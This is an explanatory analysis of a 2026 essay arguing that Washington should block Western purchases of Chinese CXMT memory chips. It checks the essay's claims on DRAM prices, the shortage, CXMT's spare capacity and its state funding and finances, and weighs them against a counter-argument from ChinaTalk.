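# "The True Cost of Cheap Chips": the August 2026 case against buying Chinese memory, and what it means for defense supply

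## What the essay argued and the background it assumes

On August 13, 2026, War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, published Faisal Akhter's *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*, an essay against buying computer memory from China. Demand for computing power had made memory chips scarce and expensive, and Apple, Dell and HP were evaluating chips from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker that the Pentagon had designated a "Chinese military company". Apple had also asked the US government for assurances that it would not later cut off the supply by sanctioning CXMT. Akhter advises Washington to refuse, add CXMT to the Entity List, an export-control list, and help the United States and its allies make more memory themselves.

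Akhter is a data center regulatory attorney at Microsoft and a judge advocate, or military lawyer, in the US Army Reserve. He writes in a personal capacity. Near the top of the essay, he discloses that Microsoft benefits when memory is plentiful and cheap. His call for more allied production would therefore help the company, but his call to keep a low-cost maker out of Western supply chains would hurt it in the near term, so a reader can't infer much about his advice from Microsoft's interest.

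Akhter was joining a campaign already under way. In May 2025, Senator Schumer's office (2025) released a letter in which lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to put CXMT on the Entity List. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, asked again on July 14, 2026, in a letter the committee published as *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). Akhter cites this second letter in support. Two days after his essay came out, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the administration opposed Apple's plan, though no rule prevented Apple from buying the chips off the shelf.

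### What memory chips do and who makes them

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, holds the data and instructions a processor is currently using. It is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. It goes into smartphones, personal computers, servers and AI systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026), and into many weapons. Flash memory, the other main type, is slower but keeps its contents without power, so devices use it to store files. China's main flash maker is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which often comes up alongside CXMT in this debate.

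Most DRAM is a commodity, meaning that one maker's chip can replace another's, because manufacturers follow common standards from JEDEC, the microelectronics industry's standards body. JEDEC's *DDR5 SDRAM* (2021), the 490-page specification for a recent generation of main memory, covers the chip's functions, electrical characteristics and package, and the signal that each contact carries. A computer maker that designs a circuit board around the standard can in principle use chips from Samsung, Micron or CXMT, but in practice it first tests each supplier's chips in its own products, a process called qualification. Suppliers that pass then compete largely on price and on how much they can deliver.

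High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM. Ordinary DRAM chips sit side by side on a circuit board. *DRAM Deficit*, published in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, explains that HBM makers stack several layers of memory, join them with microscopic vertical connections, and place the stack right next to the processor. The short distance and many connections let data move much faster, which AI processors need because they process enormous volumes of it.

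The boom in HBM has made ordinary memory scarce too, since both are made from the same silicon wafers. Tom's Hardware's *HBM is eating your RAM* explains that when the number of wafers entering production stays flat, each wafer used for HBM takes capacity away from commodity DRAM. A laptop maker with no interest in AI therefore competes with data centers for factory capacity. Memory makers cannot add capacity quickly, because a new fab (a chip factory) costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start production, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

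Few companies have survived in a business with such high costs. The DRAM revenue shares in the table come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The HBM shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Maker | Home | Share of DRAM revenue, Q2 2026 | Share of HBM, Q2 2026 |
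|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 39.4% | 33% |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 24.9% | 50% |
| Micron | United States | 23.3% | 18% |
| CXMT | China | 9.5% | none shown |
| Nanya | Taiwan | 1.7% | none shown |
| Winbond | Taiwan | 0.6% | none shown |

Akhter writes that the three large makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, supply more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM. That was true through most of 2025 but was slightly out of date by the time he wrote. Their combined share fell from about 94 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 87 percent a year later, according to Counterpoint Research, while CXMT's rose from 4 to 10 percent. The three still held about 87 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). They have no competitors in HBM. No Chinese maker was producing it in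 volume as late as the end of November, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026).

### The two government lists

The Commerce Department's Entity List names firms that nobody may send specified US-controlled goods or technology to without a license. The Pentagon's Section 1260H list names "Chinese military companies". It limits defense contracting but leaves private companies free to buy from the listed firms.

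Neither the Entity List nor the Section 1260H list is a ban on purchases. The Entity List restricts what can be supplied to a company, such as factory equipment, but not what the company sells. The Section 1260H list does not formally sanction anyone, as ARY News' *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to list of firms* points out. It works partly through reputation, by showing the Pentagon's suppliers what the US military thinks of a firm.

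When Akhter wrote, CXMT was on the Pentagon's list but not on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which had included YMTC since 2022. CXMT sued the Pentagon on August 28, 2026 to overturn its designation. Its case rests partly on DRAM being interchangeable. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*, the company argues that its chips follow the standard civilian JEDEC specification and are not defense hardware.

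### The argument in six steps

Akhter moves back and forth between Apple's history, the economics of memory and the remedy, so this section puts his argument in order below.

1. Scarcity sends buyers to CXMT. By Akhter's figures DRAM prices have roughly quadrupled since the fall of 2025, and companies whose usual suppliers can't deliver enough look for another. Apple offers to put CXMT's chips only in products that it sells in China. Akhter accepts that the need is real. He denies that CXMT can meet it soon, because Chinese customers already take everything its fabs produce. What Washington would give up by following his advice depends on how bad the shortage is and how much memory CXMT could spare for foreign customers.

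2. The harm does not require tampered chips, or phones sold outside China. Akhter concedes that the case for buying looks strongest if the only worry is a hidden vulnerability or a leak of user data, since Apple's pledge reduces that risk for Western customers. He thinks this is the wrong worry. A sound chip in a phone sold in Shanghai still brings its maker money and a reference from Apple, and in this market, as he puts it, "capital is the attack vector". On this view the thing to examine is the company behind the chip: how much of CXMT's money comes from the state, how good its technology is, and what ties it has to the Chinese military.

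3. Orders and qualification would make CXMT a credible supplier to the whole world. Akhter quotes a Citi analyst who wrote that Apple's mere interest changes the market's view of CXMT from a domestic substitute to "a credible global No. 4 DRAM maker". Apple's promise about its Chinese products does not bind any other company that takes comfort from Apple's tests. Akhter also notes that CXMT's prospectus includes plans for HBM, and he expects Western partnerships to speed them up. CXMT already has a very large home market, however, so the weight of this step lies in what Apple's business would add to it.

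4. State capital lets CXMT outlast its rivals in a downturn. Memory makers earn a great deal when supply is short and lose a great deal when it is not, and a company that can't carry the losses goes under. Akhter's examples are Qimonda in Germany and Elpida in Japan, both of which collapsed in spite of public support. CXMT is highly profitable in the present boom, but it lost money as recently as 2024, and it exists at all because the city of Hefei paid for it when private investors would not. In the next slump, Akhter argues, Beijing could let CXMT sell below cost for as long as it liked while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had to cut their spending, and each slump would move more of the market to China. Whether that is likely depends on Beijing's willingness to keep paying, and on whether today's three large makers are as fragile as Qimonda and Elpida were.

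5. Dependence on CXMT then gives Beijing leverage over computing. Here Akhter leans on Apple's own past. Apple built up its Chinese suppliers over many years, to the point where leaving became very hard, and Chinese authorities made use of that: in 2018 Apple moved its mainland customers' iCloud data and encryption keys to a state-owned operator, and in 2024 it removed Western messaging apps from its Chinese store on the day regulators ordered it to. He expects CXMT memory to start the same process "one layer deeper in the hardware stack". And because nearly every computer needs memory, and AI needs HBM in particular, he thinks the leverage would eventually reach far beyond Apple. The comparison is only as good as the likeness between an assembly network that took Apple decades to build and a standard part with several other makers.

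6. So Washington should refuse the assurances, put CXMT on the Entity List and expand allied supply. Akhter is careful about what a listing can do. It would not by itself forbid Apple to buy, and he does not expect it to put CXMT out of business. He wants it to deny CXMT Western technology and Western demand, and he points out that Apple suspended a plan to buy flash memory from YMTC after Commerce listed that company in 2022. For the shortage itself he proposes investment incentives, faster permits and long-term purchase commitments, worked out with South Korea and other allies. The judgment to make here is which measure fits the harm, and there are stronger ones available. Moolenaar and Whitesides, in the letter that the House Select Committee on China posted, also asked for an order to stop American companies from putting CXMT or YMTC memory into AI systems, data centers, federal information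 technology and critical infrastructure.

The steps of the argument depend on one another. If state money could not drive out or seriously weaken the three large makers, Apple's orders would leave the world with a fourth big supplier, and Beijing would have much less to threaten anyone with. But the call for more allied factories would make sense in a shortage even if Akhter were wrong about CXMT.

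### Where defense comes in

Very little of the essay is about military supply, although War on the Rocks writes for people who work in national security and Akhter is an Army reservist. Defense enters directly in two places. The first is the opening paragraph, where Akhter mentions that the Pentagon has designated CXMT a Chinese military company but does not describe any military work by CXMT. The second is a remark about Micron, the only DRAM producer headquartered in the United States, which has committed about $200 billion to domestic production, "including production for defense and aerospace applications".

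Moolenaar and Whitesides make a far more military case than Akhter does. They write that every purchase by an American company would directly subsidize the Chinese army's development of memory technology. Akhter describes how market effects could endanger CXMT's competitors over years, and he does not claim that purchases would subsidize the army.

Akhter also leaves out the rules on what the government may buy. The main one is Section 5949, a US law that, from December 23, 2027, will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from CXMT, YMTC or Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. If Akhter is right about downturns, the Pentagon's domestic source of DRAM could one day be weakened or gone. That follows from his argument and the remark about Micron, but he does not draw the conclusion or say how a defense contractor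 should get enough memory in the meantime.

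## Measuring the shortage and the relief CXMT could bring

Akhter claims that the prices of certain DRAM chips rose by more than 50 percent in one quarter of 2026, and that prices had roughly quadrupled since the previous fall. Readers can check both claims against TrendForce's data on contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers, usually a quarter at a time. TrendForce reports quarterly price changes for "conventional" DRAM, which excludes HBM and is close to commodity DRAM.

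### Checking the two price claims

| Quarter | Change in conventional DRAM contract price | Status | Price as a multiple of Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | outcome | 1.48 |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | outcome | 2.88 |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | forecast, repeated June 1 | 4.63 |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | estimate | 5.35 |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | forecast | 6.01 |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | forecast | 6.46 |
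| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | forecast | 6.82 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | forecast | 6.99 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | forecast | 7.17 |

The last column compounds the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges. For the first three quarters, the midpoints give 1.475 × 1.955 × 1.605, or about 4.63, so memory that cost $10 in the third quarter of 2025 cost about $46 in the second quarter of 2026. The low ends of the ranges give a factor of 4.4, and the high ends give 4.8.

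Only the first two rows are actual results. They come from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* and TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). In these titles, 1Q26 means the first quarter of 2026, and QoQ means compared with the quarter before. TrendForce first published the second-quarter forecast in March, in *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), and stood by it two-thirds of the way through the quarter. The forecast is consistent with Evertiq's report that the industry's DRAM revenue rose 59.5 percent in the second quarter while the volume of memory shipped grew only modestly, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

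In October, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) still gave TrendForce's range for the third quarter as an estimate, and that range may turn out too low. Revenue rose 24.5 percent, and Counterpoint Research put volume growth at about 4 percent, according to 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026). Together, those figures imply that the average price of all DRAM, including HBM, rose about 20 percent.

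Both of Akhter's claims hold up. The first is an understatement, since contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter and then rose by about 60 percent in the second. The second, that prices had "roughly quadrupled," is a fair summary, though the exact figure depends on what "last fall" means. By the time he wrote, prices were more than four times their average in the third quarter of 2025, and between 3.1 and 3.6 times their level in the fourth quarter, when they were already climbing.

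The forecasts are less reliable. In late October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast of that quarter's price increase from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent, and the actual increase was more than double the revised forecast. Another research firm, TechInsights, reported in *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) that first-quarter prices had exceeded the most extreme case its analysts had modeled. The 2027 figures come from a TrendForce presentation in Seoul on November 18, which EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) summarized. Counterpoint expects smaller increases until the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from about the middle of the year. Neither TrendForce nor Counterpoint forecast a fall in prices, the event that matters most to Akhter's argument about downturns.

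### Why other measures give other multiples

The prices on a company's own invoices may differ greatly from the contract figure in the table, which is an average over many products. TrendForce expected memory for personal computers to at least double in price in the first quarter of 2026, according to EMSNow's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*. For the second quarter, it expected an older type of phone memory to rise by at least 70–75 percent, according to its *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026).

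The memory makers' own average prices rose more slowly. In the fourth quarter of 2025, when contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45–50 percent, Samsung's average selling price rose about 40 percent, SK Hynix's about 25 percent and Micron's 17 percent, according to Evertiq. SK Hynix sold more HBM, whose prices moved less, and Micron had settled its contracts earlier in the upswing. As a rough check on the whole year, total revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later, or 4.65 times as much, though some of the increase came from higher volume.

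Spot prices, which buyers pay day by day for smaller lots, can fall while contract prices climb. TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2* noted that in the spring of 2026, DDR5 prices had been slipping for lack of demand just as contract prices were about to jump.

Retail prices move least, because memory is only part of a device and manufacturers first use up the chips they have in stock. If memory made up a tenth of a laptop's parts cost before the shortage, then at 4.63 times the old price it would raise the total parts cost by 36 percent and make up about a third of the new total. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* gives a similar upper figure, putting DRAM at up to 30 percent of input costs for phones and laptops. Going into 2026, before the largest memory price increases, Dell expected to raise its computer prices by 15–20 percent. Lenovo also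 announced increases, and in June Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said Apple could no longer shield its customers. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast across-the-board increases in notebook retail prices and higher retail prices for smartphones.

The shortage has hit cheap devices hardest because their makers have the thinnest margins. TrendForce found that the memory in some low-cost consumer products had come to cost more than the finished product sold for. The Internet Governance Project's *Thank the China hawks for higher prices of digital devices* (2026) quotes a report in The Next Web that India's market for phones under $100 shrank by 59 percent in a year.

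### How AI orders became a shortage of ordinary memory

The shortage began with the cloud companies. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that their capital spending would grow by 98 percent in 2026 and by another 50 percent in 2027. Memory, including flash and DRAM, would account for 47 percent of that spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, so their spending on memory would more than double in a year. Higher prices explain part of the increase. CSIS cites some estimates that data centers will use 50 to 70 percent of all memory chips made in 2026.

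Cloud companies have also changed what they order. Training a large AI model takes processors with HBM. Serving the finished model to users, called inference, also takes many general-purpose servers, which use ordinary DRAM mounted on modules called RDIMMs. TrendForce explains that as inference grew, cloud companies began buying RDIMMs of many sizes in addition to HBM.

Memory makers then moved their wafers to whatever was most profitable, which was HBM at first, but ordinary memory had caught up by late 2025. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025), Nvidia had opened talks on its 2026 HBM supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and early prices were low. DDR5 prices then rose sharply, and in October 2025 TrendForce expected DDR5 to be more profitable than the current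 generation of HBM during 2026. Even if the three large makers turned some HBM capacity back to commodity DRAM, much of that DRAM would probably go into general-purpose servers in data centers, not laptops.

Several American cloud companies have also signed multi-year supply contracts, which leave less memory for other buyers by reserving output and limit how far the maker can raise the price. In July, TrendForce predicted in *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) that from the third quarter, price increases would fall mainly on customers without such agreements and on any extra memory the cloud companies bought outside them. By the fourth quarter, price ceilings covered nearly half of the volume purchased, according to Evertiq.

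The average therefore combines smaller increases for buyers with price ceilings and larger ones for buyers without them. Suppose prices rise by 12.5 percent on average, half the volume is under a ceiling, and both halves start from the same price. If the capped price doesn't rise at all, the uncapped price has to rise by 25 percent. If the capped price rises by 5 percent, the uncapped price has to rise by 20 percent. A small buyer with no agreement should expect a larger increase than TrendForce's average, and may not get its full order at any price.

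According to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, new fabs are still years away, so the three large makers will get most of their output growth in 2026 and 2027 from newer manufacturing processes that fit more memory on each wafer, with only a small increase in the number of wafers. TrendForce first estimated that the supply of RDIMMs would grow by 15–20 percent in 2027, far more slowly than shipments of the server processors that need them.

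Some of the demand, however, is stockpiling. A shortage of processors delayed server assembly in the second quarter of 2026, and DRAM piled up at the American cloud companies. TrendForce found that they kept buying because they expected the shortage to worsen in 2027. Stockpiling deepens a shortage and can lead to a glut when buyers stop.

The Internet Governance Project disputes the usual account of the shortage and blames American policy toward China as much as AI. The argument has some merit, because export controls have kept the most advanced lithography machines from CXMT. Without the controls, the world might have more memory. But the surge in cloud orders can explain why prices doubled in early 2026, and the controls can't, because they have been in place under successive administrations.

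### Supply in October and November 2026

By the autumn, prices were rising more slowly, but supply remained tight. In October, Evertiq reported that server memory was still short and that shortages of components, packaging and testing capacity were also limiting output. PC makers were buying aggressively because they feared that the supply of PC memory would shrink in 2027 as memory makers gave more capacity to servers.

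In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, published on October 27, Han (2026) cited industry sources who said supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. As a figure for total output, this looks wrong, because it is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's expectation, reported on December 1, that shipments would grow in the fourth quarter. Han's sources may have been describing the supply left for buyers outside the long-term agreements, where a drop of that size is at least conceivable.

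TrendForce attributes the slower price growth to the ceilings in those agreements and to PC and phone makers reaching the limit of what they can pay. Neither reason involves more memory becoming available. The increases are also still large in money terms, because each smaller percentage applies to a much higher price. At the midpoints in the table, the rise forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 equals about 67 percent of the price before the run began, compared with 48 percent for the first jump, in late 2025.

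No one knows how long the shortage will last. According to CSIS, Intel's chief executive saw no relief until 2028, while the head of SK Hynix expected demand to exceed supply through the end of the decade. SK Hynix benefits when customers believe that, because fear of a long shortage leads them to sign long agreements. But Dell's chief executive, whose company has to buy the chips, also warned that the crisis could run until 2030, according to TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028*.

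### How much memory CXMT could spare

Akhter's statement that CXMT's output is "already entirely allocated to domestic Chinese demand" is close to the truth. The company's capacity was reportedly full through 2027, with its fabs running at 95 percent, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026). Its customers include Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Lenovo and Xiaomi, and industry executives expect its new capacity to serve mainly the Chinese market, according to KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, said in November the company had signed long-term agreements with several major customers.

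"Entirely" goes too far, though. In July, *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* (Lee, 2026) described a rush of orders from computer brands that took reports of Apple's tests and lobbying as a sign that Washington might allow the purchases. Those orders helped fill CXMT's order book to the end of 2027. On August 5, a week before Akhter's essay came out, *Sources say HP, Asus, and Acer begin adopting CXMT memory chips* (TechNode, 2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that all three companies had started using CXMT's memory. So CXMT has accepted orders from some foreign brands, but a company that orders now will wait a long time.

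TrendForce cites an estimate that Apple's devices for China need about 600 million gigabytes of memory, from 50 million units with 12 gigabytes each. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion. If it charged the market's average price, which Counterpoint put at $1.90 per gigabit, it sold roughly 1.2 billion gigabytes that quarter, or 4.7 billion at an annual rate. Apple's devices for China would then take about an eighth of a year's output. If CXMT charged less than the average, its output was larger and Apple's share would be smaller.

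CXMT's spare capacity is less than an eighth of its output, so Apple could get that much only if other customers got less. Xiaomi or Lenovo would then have to look to Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron for the same memory, and total supply would not increase. Because commodity DRAM is interchangeable, when CXMT adds capacity and sells all of it in China, its Chinese customers need less from the three large makers, which leaves more for everyone else. American companies therefore benefit somewhat from CXMT's growth even if they never buy its chips.

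CXMT's capacity is growing considerably. The research firm Yole put CXMT at 11.1 percent of the world's DRAM capacity and expects 13.9 percent by 2027, according to KrASIA. Shilov (2026), in *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*, reported a higher estimate, in which CXMT would nearly match Micron's capacity by the end of 2026 if it could get enough lithography machines. Even so, Li (2026) reported in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26, accelerates server memory* that CXMT expected supply to stay tight through the second half of 2026.

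### What a fourth supplier could do to prices

The best case for buying from CXMT is that it would give buyers such as Apple and HP bargaining power over the three large memory makers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, makes this case in *Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, though it agrees with Akhter that Chinese customers have taken up CXMT's capacity. Once Apple or HP has qualified CXMT's chips, it can threaten to move its orders, and the three makers might accept lower margins or offer better contract terms to keep it. ChinaTalk concludes that Washington should allow the purchases, and estimates that price increases over the following months could be 5 to 15 percent lower.

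The article also claims that full access for CXMT could raise the global supply of commodity DRAM by "over 25%", a larger figure that readers could easily mistake for the expected gain. The calculation starts from factory capacity in wafers per month: 650,000 to 700,000 for Samsung, 500,000 for SK Hynix, 340,000 to 500,000 for Micron and 300,000 for CXMT. ChinaTalk takes the midpoints, then subtracts 40 percent of the three large makers' wafers and 20 percent of CXMT's for HBM. That leaves CXMT with 240,000 wafers, which is 25.1 percent of the other three's 957,000.

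ChinaTalk itself calls this calculation naive, and it has three flaws as a measure of relief. The 240,000 wafers are already being produced and sold, so access to the American market would not add them to world supply. By ChinaTalk's own account, CXMT's manufacturing process is also at least three generations behind, so each wafer yields less memory. And the capacity figures are uncertain. They put CXMT's share of the four companies' wafers at about 16 percent, well above Yole's figure of 11.1 percent of world capacity. On the other hand, Downing reported that CXMT still had no HBM in volume production in late November, so it probably had more than 240,000 wafers for commodity DRAM.

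The estimate of 5 to 15 percent has no calculation behind it. ChinaTalk says the true effect is "impossible to pin down" and offers a rough guess. The wording also allows two readings that lead to very different savings. Take the 12.5 percent rise that TrendForce forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026:

| Reading of "5% to 15%" | Price rise with CXMT qualified | Saving on the price paid |
|---|---|---|
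| The increase itself is 5–15% smaller | 10.6–11.9% | 0.6–1.7% |
| The increase is 5–15 percentage points lower | between a 7.5% rise and a 2.5% fall | 4.4–13.3% |

On the first, literal reading, the saving on a laptop in which memory is a third of the parts bill would be at most about half a percent of that bill. On the second reading, it could exceed 4 percent, which a manufacturer would notice.

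A threat to switch to CXMT has to be believable to work, and in this market it is weak. A supplier fears losing a customer when it would be left with unsold chips. If HP declines Samsung's chips, Samsung can currently sell them to a cloud company, perhaps at a better price. HP also can't move much of its business to CXMT, whose output is committed until the end of 2027. ChinaTalk acknowledges this problem but argues that the threat is still credible enough to trim margins somewhat. It also warns that the savings would shrink if CXMT simply charged what its rivals charge. That seems to have happened, since CXMT's gross margin in the third quarter was 89.5 percent, according to 박, and a company undercutting the market would be unlikely to earn that much.

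The ChinaTalk article describes the three large memory makers moving from fixed-price agreements to deals that let them adjust the price after delivery, and suggests that competition from CXMT might reverse this. The cloud companies have since gained some price protection another way, by committing to buy for several years in return for price ceilings. Apple was close to a multiyear agreement with Samsung in November, according to a Korean newspaper report relayed by EconoTimes. Apple's interest in CXMT may have helped it negotiate, but a large customer offering years of guaranteed orders already has plenty of bargaining power.

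Price changes since the summer don't show whether ChinaTalk's estimate is right. Increases slowed after HP, Asus and Acer reportedly began using CXMT's memory, but TrendForce had forecast the slowdown in early July, and the ceilings and weak consumer demand are enough to explain it. A proper test would compare what Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron charge similar buyers for the same type of memory. If computer makers that have qualified CXMT get no better quotes than those that haven't, the bargaining effect is close to zero and the estimate is too high. The estimate would be too low if makers that have qualified CXMT won discounts of more than 15 percent, or if CXMT's new fabs started production early and sold much of their output abroad below the market price.

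The effect should grow once memory is plentiful again, because the three large makers would then have unsold chips and reason to fear losing orders. ChinaTalk expects that to happen around 2028 and suggests that the United States could shut CXMT out then. But a qualified CXMT would also be most useful to its customers at that time, and Akhter expects it to start taking market share from its rivals then.

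## Checking CXMT's state funding, technology and military ties

CXMT's state funding matters most to Akhter's argument, because whether the company would take market share in a slump depends mainly on whether anyone will cover its losses. Its technology matters less. The Pentagon's military label matters least, because a court could strike it down without affecting his claims about prices and market share.

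### Who paid for CXMT

The Hefei city government founded CXMT with Zhu Yiming, who had already founded the Beijing chip designer GigaDevice, according to The Wire China's *CXMT Company in the News* (2026). Private investors thought that DRAM was too expensive to enter and that Samsung and SK Hynix were too far ahead. Hefei stepped in during 2016 and took 80 percent of the first phase of a wafer fab, according to the South China Morning Post. Later investors included Anhui province's investment company, the second phase of China's national chip fund (the "Big Fund"), Alibaba, a Xiaomi fund and several insurers.

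State-owned shareholders held 36.29 percent of CXMT just before it sold shares to the public in July 2026, according to The Standard's *What is CXMT and how did it become China's DRAM champion*. The state's financial interest may be larger. CXMT's biggest shareholder, with 21.67 percent, is an investment partnership called Qinghui Jidian. *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of CXMT's half-year report, shows that a state-owned Hefei company holds 48.9 percent of that partnership, which is proportionally equivalent to 10.6 percent of CXMT. If the 36.29 percent counts only direct holdings, the state's total interest was close to 47 percent.

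CXMT says that nobody controls it. According to its stock market listing document, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), no shareholder can choose a majority of the eleven directors. That is true of each shareholder individually, but state-owned bodies nominate four of the six directors nominated by shareholders: two from the Big Fund, one from Hefei and one from Anhui. Acting together, these four would be the strongest bloc on the board, though still short of a majority.

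Outside investors have also put money into CXMT's fab companies. CXMT and its subsidiaries own only 30.68 percent of one major fab company and 31.72 percent of another, in Beijing. They control both through voting agreements with co-investors, including Hefei's industrial investment company. CXMT's own shareholder list therefore leaves out part of what local governments have invested.

Akhter writes that the national chip plan "directly capitalized" CXMT's expansion and that sovereign wealth insulates the company. The Big Fund held 8.73 percent of CXMT before the share sale, much less than the holdings tied to Hefei. The city has been CXMT's main public backer, and its budget is much smaller than the central government's.

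### Losses until 2024, then enormous profits

The table combines the listing document with CXMT's draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025). It also uses the 2026 results in the half-year summary, 王's *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (2026) and 杨's *长鑫科技前三季净利1320.4亿元* (2026). The second-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the first quarter.

| Period | Revenue, billion yuan | Profit or loss for CXMT's shareholders, billion yuan |
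|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.3 | −8.3 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | −16.3 |
| 2024 | 24.2 | −7.1 |
| 2025 | 61.8 | 1.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 50.8 | 24.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 99.5 | 52.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 118.7 | 54.4 |

Akhter's figures differ because he uses results for the whole group, including the share that belongs to co-investors in the fabs. On that basis, CXMT lost 9.05 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2024 and earned 33 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, a figure Caixin (2026) also gives. Both numbers are right, but only about three-quarters of the first-quarter profit belonged to CXMT's own shareholders.

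"The True Cost of Cheap Chips" presents it as telling that CXMT lost money in 2024 while memory prices were rising, and CXMT's own average prices did rise 55 percent that year. The loss came largely from depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the cost of a fab over its working life. Depreciation on plant and equipment was 14.9 billion yuan, well above the loss, and it reflected fabs that CXMT's backers and lenders had already paid for. Day-to-day operations brought in 6.9 billion yuan of cash, so CXMT was no longer using up cash to make chips.

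The two years before that fit Akhter's description better. CXMT's gross margin was −3.7 percent in 2022 and −2.2 percent in 2023, meaning that on average it sold memory for less than it cost to produce. Losses were common across the industry in that slump, and a company still filling new fabs has high costs per chip. The accounts show that CXMT's owners kept it going through these losses, but not whether it priced low to hurt its competitors or simply had costs above the market price.

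CXMT's 2026 profits are weak evidence of how it would fare in the next slump. According to the listing document, DRAM prices ranged from $1.78 to $7.89 per gigabyte between 2015 and 2025. Counterpoint's average for the third quarter of 2026 works out at $15.20, nearly twice the old peak, although that average includes HBM. CXMT warned investors that such price increases can't last and that it could return to losses.

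### Could it sell below cost "indefinitely"?

Public money can reach a chipmaker in several forms, and they are not equally good evidence that the state will bear losses.

State equity is money the state pays for shares. The company never has to repay it, so it can absorb losses. Hefei and the other public shareholders stayed invested through years of losses, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, credits their patience with carrying CXMT for almost a decade before it made a profit. But buying shares is also a bet on a gain, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 28)* (2026) put the Hefei government's paper profit at about 1.16 trillion yuan after the first day of trading. Hefei's record shows that it will wait a long time for a return, but doesn't show that it would accept none.

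A cheap loan lowers a company's costs every year, but the company still has to repay the principal. A lender shows that it is willing to bear losses only if it forgives the debt or keeps extending the loan to a borrower that can't pay. CXMT had total liabilities of 196.6 billion yuan at the end of March 2026, equal to about half its assets. That total includes unpaid bills as well as loans, and it doesn't show how cheap the loans were.

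Grants are the clearest form of state support because the company neither repays them nor gives up shares. Chinese companies report many one-off grants under "non-recurring" items, which reduced CXMT's 2024 loss by a net 0.7 billion yuan, equal to a tenth of the loss that remained. CXMT may have received more than that in grants, because companies can record regular grants elsewhere in their accounts and one-off losses lower the net figure.

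An ordinary share sale suggests less reliance on the state, because the buyers expect a return and can sell if they stop expecting one. CXMT first sought 29.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026), and raised 57.6 billion. ChinaTalk takes the sale as evidence that CXMT doesn't have unlimited government money and needs billions of dollars from outside investors to grow. But not all of the money was clearly private, because a quarter of the shares went to selected "strategic" investors, including portfolios of the national social security fund and a fund for restructuring state enterprises.

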